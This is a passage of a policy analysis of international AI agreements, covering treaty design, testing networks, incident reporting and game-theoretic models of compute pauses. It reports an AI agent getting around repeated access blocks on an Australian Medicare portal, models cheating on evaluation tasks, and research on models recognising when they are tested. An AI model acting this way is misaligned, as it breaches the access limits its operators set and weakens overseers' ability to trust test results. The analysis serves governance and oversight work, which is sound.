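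The evidence for these conjectures is thinner than their summary suggests. About 70% of all findings from the project's eight case studies were strongly positive, but support for the two conjectures on adding issues came mainly from Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's study of environmental problems. When one state pollutes and another suffers, the polluter has no reason to join a treaty that only threatens it with penalties. Downstream states may have to pay the polluter to stop, which adds another issue to the deal. A study of international aviation gave a less favourable result, though its author argued that aviation already covered enough subjects to make outside links unnecessary. No study tested a related conjecture that larger groups include more issues.

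The project did worse in predicting that states would limit membership when enforcement was hard, to keep out those who wouldn't cooperate. All three studies that addressed this prediction contradicted it, two of them with qualifications. States rarely expel one another from agreements, and excluding an upstream polluter doesn't protect the people downstream. An AI agreement that left out a state with a reckless frontier developer would have the same weakness.

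These conjectures are about which agreements states choose to make, so even if governments do add issues when enforcement is hard, the wider agreements may not last longer. The conjectures do count against the assumption that hard problems call for short agendas. Narrowing a mandate is safest when the agreement on each remaining issue would last on its own, and riskiest when states accept terms on one issue in return for concessions on another.

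### One treaty, a framework or several agreements

One of at least three ways governments could arrange their AI commitments is a comprehensive treaty, which would put the main rules in one text from the start. In 2024, Maral Niazi proposed something close to this, a Universal Convention on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity to protect values such as dignity, privacy and freedom. A single treaty leaves governments the most room to trade concessions across subjects, but multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so early mistakes about a fast-changing technology could last for decades.

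Under a *framework convention*, states first agree on general aims and set up a regular conference, then negotiate detailed rules in separate treaties called protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024. Its aims would include sharing AI's benefits and reducing severe global risks, and it would have a protocol on public safety and security.

Protocols vary greatly in how long they take to enter into force after their parent conventions, according to dates Villalobos and Maas collected in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

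| Parent convention | Later agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid for AI. The convention would cover many subjects but immediately impose detailed duties where states already agree, possibly including bans on the most dangerous systems. It would also list the protocols states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets depend on compliance.

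The hybrid would shorten the delay only if governments agree on demanding commitments. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for such resolutions without giving anything up. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate.

Optional protocols can also undo a trade. In the example above, B would join the protocols on incident reports and computing power but not the one on testing, so it would gain 4 a year and A would gain nothing. A framework that relies on compensation would therefore have to make access to one protocol depend on joining another, which brings back some of the difficulty of a comprehensive treaty.

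The remaining option is several independent agreements. In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor used the term *regime complex* for a loosely connected set of institutions with no overall hierarchy. They argued that a regime complex could adapt better than a single comprehensive regime when states' interests differed. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to develop this way, with different bodies assessing the science, setting standards, sharing benefits and dealing with security. Each body could have its own members, and some could start without a treaty.

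Klein and Patrick also point out that nobody coordinates a regime complex, so its institutions can duplicate some work and neglect other problems. A dissatisfied state can turn to a friendlier body or create a rival. Villalobos and Maas describe how this could happen with AI. The United States and its allies might make one agreement on model safety, while China and many developing countries made another that emphasised sharing benefits. The two groups would then settle safety and benefit sharing separately, when they could have traded concessions on one for concessions on the other.

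Independent agreements offer most of the benefits with little risk when each party would keep its commitments anyway, as with exchanging safety research or warnings. But restraints that leave some states worse off require a source of compensation for those states.

### Links outside the text

Separate agreements can still support one another if governments expect a breach of one to affect the rest. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of a treaty to keep their flexibility or accommodate different kinds of parties, while implicitly understanding that a breach could still be punished. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no formal punishment provisions, although its parties have serious reasons to fear cheating.

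An informal link between two agreements can deter cheating even if it is uncertain and the text of the agreement at risk doesn't mention it. In the earlier example with a *δ* of 0.5, a state that stopped reporting its training runs saved 1 now and lost only 0.5 later. Suppose it also has a separate agreement to exchange warnings, worth 4 in later periods. If it thinks cheating on reporting carries at least a one-in-eight chance of losing the warnings too, its expected loss rises to 1 or more, and it no longer gains by cheating.

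But the other state must be willing to carry out the threat. In May 1972, the American SALT delegation formally declared that if the two sides didn't agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. Five years passed without such limits, and the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years. It still valued the treaty even without those limits, so leaving would have hurt both sides.

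Governments can also link issues without their partners' agreement. In 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, though no climate agreement had connected the two issues. A clause separating an AI agreement from other disputes would make such a suspension harder to justify, but a sufficiently angry government could still stop attending talks.

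## Agreements on testing and disclosure

An agreement to cooperate on AI testing may require only that governments' experts compare methods, or it may require that no company release a model until it has passed a test. Between these, governments can test the same model together, or accept each other's results so that developers needn't repeat a test in every country. A state gains little by cheating on an agreement to compare methods, but a lot by letting its companies release models that haven't passed.

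| Commitment | What a party gains by cheating | How others would notice | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | It uses others' methods and hides its best ones | Its contributions look thin | Their own new methods |
| Joint exercises | It saves staff time, or steers the scoring to favour its companies | They run the same tests and get other scores | A place in the next exercise |
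| Recognition of results | Its developers pass easy tests and enter other markets | They retest some models, or a model causes harm | Recognition of its later results |
| Tests required before release | Its developers release sooner | Often they wouldn't | Market access, chips or their own testing |

Required tests are the hardest of these to enforce, because a party gains a lot by skipping one and the others might not notice soon enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it.

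### How ten governments compare methods

The main forum for sharing methods is a network of government testing institutes that started in November 2024 and does not include China. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from the British science ministry (DSIT).

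In their original mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to build common testing practices, run joint exercises and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". A member that shares no results therefore does not breach the statement.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since changed its name again to include "Super Intelligence". NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

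The network's joint exercises have mostly examined testing methods. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the United States among the participants. They gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers varied with the language and the type of harm. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and again concentrated on problems of method.

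By the time the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had completed their first guidance for independent evaluators. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and log what happened.

This work is close to pure coordination. An institute that uses its own scoring rules can't compare its results with anyone else's, so it has little reason to depart from the common ones. It could still free-ride by contributing nothing, but a published method is as useful to each member when fifty governments use it as when ten do. The network has survived a change of American president and a change of purpose, which fits this reading, though it may also have survived because members have to do little.

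### When one government controls access

Getting access to an unreleased model is much harder than comparing methods. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model can do, and some tests take place in classified facilities. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that all three companies also agreed to give models to the British institute.

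A few months later, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outsiders until American authorities judged them secure, which cut off the British institute. The administration reversed this policy in October (CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

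Britain recovered its access by persuasion. It couldn't have retaliated by withholding models from CAISI, because it has no comparable frontier developers. It could have stopped sharing its findings, but the United States now has its own testing institute and would have lost less than Britain. Shared membership of the network gave Britain no right to the models either. Specific reciprocity over access to models therefore works best between states that both host leading developers. The United States and China are the clearest such pair, but they are also the two governments least likely to give each other access to an unreleased model.

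### Accepting another state's results

When two countries recognize each other's test results, each can respond to cheating by ending recognition. Suppose A lets B's developers sell in A's market once B's institute has passed their models. B gains 1 each time it passes a dangerous model that an honest test would have failed, and A's recognition is worth 20 to B in later periods. If A retests one model in twenty and ends recognition when it finds a false pass, B's expected loss from each false pass is also 1, so B no longer gains by cheating. If a retest exposes only half of all false passes, A has to retest one model in ten to get the same result.

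A similar system for cars shows how recognition can fail. A car that one EU member state has approved can be sold in all the others. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only while they lasted. Researchers in the United States found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. The EU kept its system of recognition, but later gave the European Commission power to check cars already on sale and required member states to do more such checks.

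Governments are slow to recognize each other's checks where mistakes are dangerous. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. American regulators assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately and finished only in 2019, even though they could rely on a mature science of drug manufacturing.

Recognition also gets harder to manage with more parties. If ten governments each had to assess the other nine, they would need 90 assessments, although a shared accreditation body could reduce that to ten. Developers would also look for the most lenient institute whose approval everyone accepted. In a two-party agreement, the one partner harmed by a lenient institute has a strong reason to investigate, but when nine partners are harmed, each may leave the retesting to another.

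### Why a test may fail to settle a dispute

Two honest institutes can disagree about the same model. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

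The estimate depends on whether a cheating run counts as a failure, which lowers it, or a success, which raises it. There is a case for both, since the model didn't do the task as set, but finding a way around it may take considerable ability.

Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The developer's government could cite 11.3 hours and say the model was exempt, while its rival could cite 71 hours and accuse it of a breach. Neither would be lying, and rerunning the test wouldn't help, because they would disagree about how to score it. The parties would have to agree on the scoring rule before anyone knew which country's models it would favour, and revise it whenever models found a new way to cheat.

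Such disagreements could regularly cause false alarms. If two competent institutes disagree about one model in ten, and the agreement covers ten new models a year, the annual chance of at least one dispute is 65%. A treaty could reduce the number of disputes by treating results near a threshold as inconclusive and providing for further tests.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can tell the difference doesn't necessarily act on it, but the possibility makes a good test result weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release. A suspicious government could also claim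 that the developer had trained the model to pass, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. Monitoring models in real use would help, as road tests of the cars did, but it can only begin after release.

Some tests lose their value when institutes share them. CAISI and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry procedures with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the developers of such a test must keep its data away from models, because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. Questions about weapons or hacking could also help an attacker directly. AISI reports that Canada's institute therefore argues for disclosing a test's aim and method but withholding dangerous datasets and successful ways of breaking safeguards.

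A rival has little reason to trust a result when it can't see the questions. The evaluators could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, which would let them prove later that they hadn't changed the test after a bad result, but the rival still couldn't judge whether the questions were any good. CAISI has worked with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential. If these methods mature, a state might run its own questions on a rival's model without either side seeing the other's material.

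### What Washington and Beijing have offered to share

Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He didn't promise that either country would share results, give the other's evaluators access or hold back a model that failed.

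Even defining terms may take work. Before the first talks in September, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the United States and China to try to agree on the meaning of basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Both countries benefit from a common definition, and neither gains by secretly using a different one.

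Some Chinese scholars favour the same limited approach. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the views of one who called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluation, a dialogue on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. Parallel exercises would suit rivals well because each country could run an agreed test on its own models and disclose only which parts of the method had failed.

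Exchanging test methods can do harm, however. A good test for cyber-offence shows which abilities its authors worry about, and developers can use it to measure their progress towards those abilities. The two countries would risk little by sharing tests of whether a model obeys a command to stop, but they would probably want something in return for their best tests of hacking or weapons design.

### What companies tell governments

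Disclosure usually starts with a company, because governments seldom know what happens inside a developer's systems. The widest international arrangement for company reports came from the G7, which wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code, under Japan's presidency in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025.

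Companies that take part in the Hiroshima framework answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had submitted reports by April 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

The framework needs little enforcement, because companies choose to take part and mainly describe procedures they are willing to publicise. A company could exaggerate, and readers might find out only when an incident contradicted its report. The other participants would then have nothing specific to withhold in response. More companies or countries can join without burdening the existing participants, and their reports make comparison easier. But a questionnaire about procedures doesn't cover particular accidents as they happen, so Australia would not have learned from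 it that an AI agent had entered one of its government's servers.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then tried a statistics site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent got around repeated blocks and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

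Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the timeline from documents the government released on 23 November. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

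| Interval | Days | Duty that would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's internal record | 55 | Monitoring agents while they run |
| From the record to the email | 29 | A deadline for telling the victim |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A staffed contact point in each government |

Most of the criticism was about the 29-day delay. If OpenAI had had to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. A duty to send a short warning at once and a full report later would remove this excuse.

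But most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. If it had found the access within a week and still taken 29 days to write, Australia would have heard on 24 July, 48 days sooner. So a monitoring duty would have helped more than a reporting deadline, and the two together would have cut the delay from 84 days to about ten. Monitoring so many runs is expensive, but an automatic alarm could plausibly catch an agent that keeps trying to get past blocks on a government site.

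A duty to report also has to cover the right events. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably didn't cover the Medicare case. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California.

In October, after Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, a new US federal task force declared that prompt reporting was not optional, but its statement named no penalties (RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*). Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was designing a reporting process and considering making it mandatory (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*,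 2026).

### Designing the US–China incident channel

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. If the United States had promised in June to warn Australia about AI incidents, it would have had nothing to pass on until OpenAI looked at its own records. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would therefore both need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. Some incidents drop out at each step. If developers detect 80% of incidents and report 80% of those to their government, and the government passes on 80% of what it hears, the other country will learn of about half.

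Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create such a channel but have published no rules for it. Bessent had first proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) omit the national security condition and refer to "SI incidents" and "AI incidents". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, that the details were still to come. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's interview after the summit dealt with military AI and chips rather than the channel.

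Analysts have suggested several definitions of an incident, and the Medicare case would meet some but not others. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include the Medicare case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude it. Whether the case would meet Bessent's original national-security test is arguable.

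A broad definition of a reportable incident would produce many trivial reports as agents become more common, while a narrow one would miss early warnings. The governments could exchange a monthly list of cases of unauthorised access and call each other immediately about anything that affects hospitals, power grids or weapons. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

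The channel also needs people at each end who can understand a report and act on it. At the 2024 US-China AI talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. Triolo suggests giving the job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. Career staff would also be more likely than political appointees to remain after an election.

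Fast disclosure matters most when an accident looks like an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. A 72-hour deadline would have been quick for Medicare but would be much too slow for a power grid. A first message could be sent within hours and state only that an agent had escaped, what it was attacking and how to block it.

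Whether a government reports an accident could depend on how the recipient is allowed to use the report. In the same interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could expect Washington to cite any admitted accident as a reason to tighten chip controls. The two governments could agree to use reports only to repair systems and find the cause of the accident, and not to publish them or use them to justify sanctions. Neither could prove that the other's intelligence agencies were complying, but each could see if the other used a report publicly.

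### Whether a rival would report its own accident

OpenAI took weeks to tell a friendly government about an accident that apparently harmed nobody. A government reporting to a rival has more to lose. Suppose an agent from a developer in B enters a government system in A. Reporting it would make B worse off by *r*, through embarrassment and through what the report reveals about its models. If B keeps quiet, A will find out with probability *q* and may treat the intrusion as an attack, which would make B worse off by *m*. B does better to report when

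qm > r.

If *m* is 10 and *r* is 1, B should report whenever A has more than a 10% chance of finding out. If A would want detailed logs as proof that the intrusion was an accident, *r* might rise to 4, and the chance would have to exceed 40%.

Reciprocity gives B another reason to report. Suppose A's future incident reports are worth 6 to B, and A would stop sending them if it caught B hiding an accident. B then risks losing 16 instead of 10, so with *r* at 4 it reports when the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. But A can only act on this threat if it discovers the accident, and Australia found nothing for almost three months. Better monitoring of government networks would therefore make a rival more likely to report accidents, as well as making the networks safer.

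These figures hold only if A believes the report. B could attack deliberately and call it a malfunction, so A has reason to be sceptical. If *r* is 1 and A would believe B only half the time, B's expected loss from reporting is 6, and without reciprocity B would stay silent unless the chance of discovery were above 60%. A serious report would be easier to believe if the channel had already carried many accurate reports of minor incidents.

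The Chernobyl accident fits this account. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Concealment was unlikely to last because the radiation crossed borders. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give notice "forthwith" of civil nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. States may mark information as confidential, and reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is optional. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. States might be more willing to agree to a channel for reporting AI accidents if it had a similar exemption for military systems, though some of the most dangerous accidents could then go unreported.

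States can disclose some problems without exposing weakness. If B finds a flaw in software that both countries use, it loses little by warning A, as long as it didn't plan to exploit the flaw itself. An agent that has copied itself onto servers around the world also threatens its home country's government, which may need foreign help to remove it. States would probably report such cases without any threat of retaliation. Reciprocity matters for accidents that only one side has suffered, and for test results that show how far ahead or behind a country is.

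### Telling many governments at once

When two governments share secret test or incident reports, each has to trust only the other not to leak them. If each government with access to a report has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak in a given year is 4% with two governments, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. A larger group could protect sensitive details by sending the full report only to the affected country and a short summary to everyone else. The other governments would still learn from the summary what kind of failure to look for.

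When more states receive a report, more of them can also penalise the state that made it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and their government promptly told the World Health Organization. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Each government wanted to protect its own population, but together they made early reporting look like a mistake. Two states can negotiate a solution to this problem, since each may be the next to report. In a large group, a country that has never had to report an incident may see little reason to hold back. The agreement would therefore need a rule against penalising prompt disclosure, and enough members willing to follow it even when they were frightened.

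## Agreements on compute

Compute is easier to monitor than the quality of a safety test, partly because a large cluster of chips needs buildings, power and cooling that satellites can see. Governments could register their large clusters, report large training runs, cap the compute used in any one run, or pause frontier development altogether. The stricter the measure, the more a state can gain by secretly breaking it.

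| Commitment | What a party gains by a secret breach | What the others must check |
|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters | Privacy, and a place to break other promises later | Where the chips are |
| Report large training runs | Secrecy about a model that it could lawfully train | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Cap training compute | A stronger model than its rivals may train | Locations, uses and the total compute in each run |
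| Pause frontier development | A lead that grows every month while rivals stand still | Locations, uses, totals, and research that needs few chips |

A state gains more from cheating on an agreement when the other parties are giving up more. If the only rule is to report large training runs, a state that hides one gets a model its rivals were also free to train. Under a pause, its rivals have stopped, so each month of hidden work adds to its lead. A hidden data centre also becomes more valuable under a pause, because the state could use it to break the pause. Governments that start with a register and later add a pause therefore increase the temptation to falsify the register.

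### What inspectors can find

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines a register, reporting and a cap with a ban on some research. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Each party would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and move it into a monitored facility. Parties would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

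Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft requires advance approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, which these chips would take about a week to reach, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them two years. An undeclared cluster below the register's threshold could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

Larger hidden clusters are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned level in about 12 days. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce the cap, and the draft also relies on sales records, police investigations, whistleblowers and inspections.

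To enforce reporting or a cap, inspectors must also know what the chips are doing. They can't reliably verify this remotely with today's chips, so the draft gives them continuing physical access. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run between the two thresholds, after seeing the code and data. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, verification requires states to reveal much of what their companies want to keep secret.

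A host country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

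### How a pause runs out of time

Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

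If both countries pause but continue to install chips, a secret programme that starts later closes the same gap faster. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The leader has to discover the breach and restart within that time, which shrinks even though its visible lead stays the same.

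The countries can pay for monitoring to discover breaches sooner. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances without a response gets 3.2, while the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Monitoring at intensity *m* would expose a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month and costs each country 27*m*, whether or not it cheats. If the time to respond is *w* months, a cheater escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw). If the other side catches it, both race. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

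2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−mw),

which simplifies to

m ≥ 0.383/w.

Each country will accept the monitoring only if it loses no more from being monitored than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
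| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. After that, they could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that they would prefer to race.

As in the testing game, monitoring can deter a breach without being likely to catch it. At the lowest monitoring intensity that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The pause therefore depends on both governments calculating correctly that cheating would not benefit them.

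### What changes the date

Two changes would make the pause last longer. In the first, the countries promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that they do. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game lowers the assumed risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing to about 2.6. The countries then need only 5.4 months to respond, and the pause is supportable until month 25.5.

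The second change, halving the cost of monitoring, makes the pause supportable until month 31.8. The pause doesn't fail at that point, but the game no longer applies, because only 4.2 months of the planned 36 remain and the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower could overtake it.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
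| Verified, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

These dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also chosen. The model assumes monitors never make false accusations, although more intensive monitoring would probably produce more of them. It also fixes the time to respond to a breach by the leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the date moves forward to month 12.4.

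Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still be first to build an AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breach wouldn't be decisive.

The risk of catastrophe matters most. The game assumes that a race has a 40% chance of ending in one, but the scenario behind the rest of the model implies about 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the pause is supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, pausing is worth so little that the agreement is supportable only until month 0.1.

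Growing compute shortens the time to respond whenever the frontier stays still while potential cheaters acquire more chips, so this result is much more robust than any specific date. It also suggests keeping each term of a pause short. If the pause lasts less than 12 months, a follower that cheats from the first day still can't overtake the leader before the scheduled restart, even if nobody detects the cheating. If both comply and want a second term at month 12, that term would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to give the same protection.

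A fixed end date does less harm here than in the repeated testing game, where a state gains immediately by cheating in the last period. A state that cheats on a pause must work for months before it benefits. But these short terms protect only the leader, and the follower would still need some assurance that the leader wasn't advancing in secret.

### When winning is worth the risk

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves out the cost of monitoring and compares the value of winning a race with the danger of running one. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two blocs, and winning is worth *W*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the bloc that defected first wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable when

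W(1 − p)q < 1.

The paper's example sets *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, based partly on a survey of machine-learning researchers. With these values, the agreement holds as long as the first to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | The agreement holds if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
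| 2.5 | 10% | 44% |

Faster detection reduces the head start, but it can't reduce *q* much below 50% between equal rivals. In the last row, defecting at even odds is still worth 1.125, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, so each bloc would need at least 0.125 more from the agreement to stay. The other side could offer concessions if only the leader is tempted, but if both are tempted, they need gains from another issue, such as trade.

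Treating defeat as equivalent to catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it probably would be. If losing to the rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *q* in the original example falls from 74% to 68%.

The paper also misstates one of its conditions. It says that if *p* is above 1/*W*, the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning, but its own inequality gives *p* > 1 − 1/*W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2, but when *W* is 4, the stated threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%. With *W* still at 4, a 30% risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, defecting would be worth 1.4, so the agreement would fail even though it meets the stated condition.

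The hardware model assumes that if one state cheats, the other always restarts the race, so a more dangerous race always makes the agreement more stable. Gan's model shows that greater danger does not always have this effect, because it discourages the other state from responding as well as discouraging cheating, and a cheater that expects no response has less to fear.

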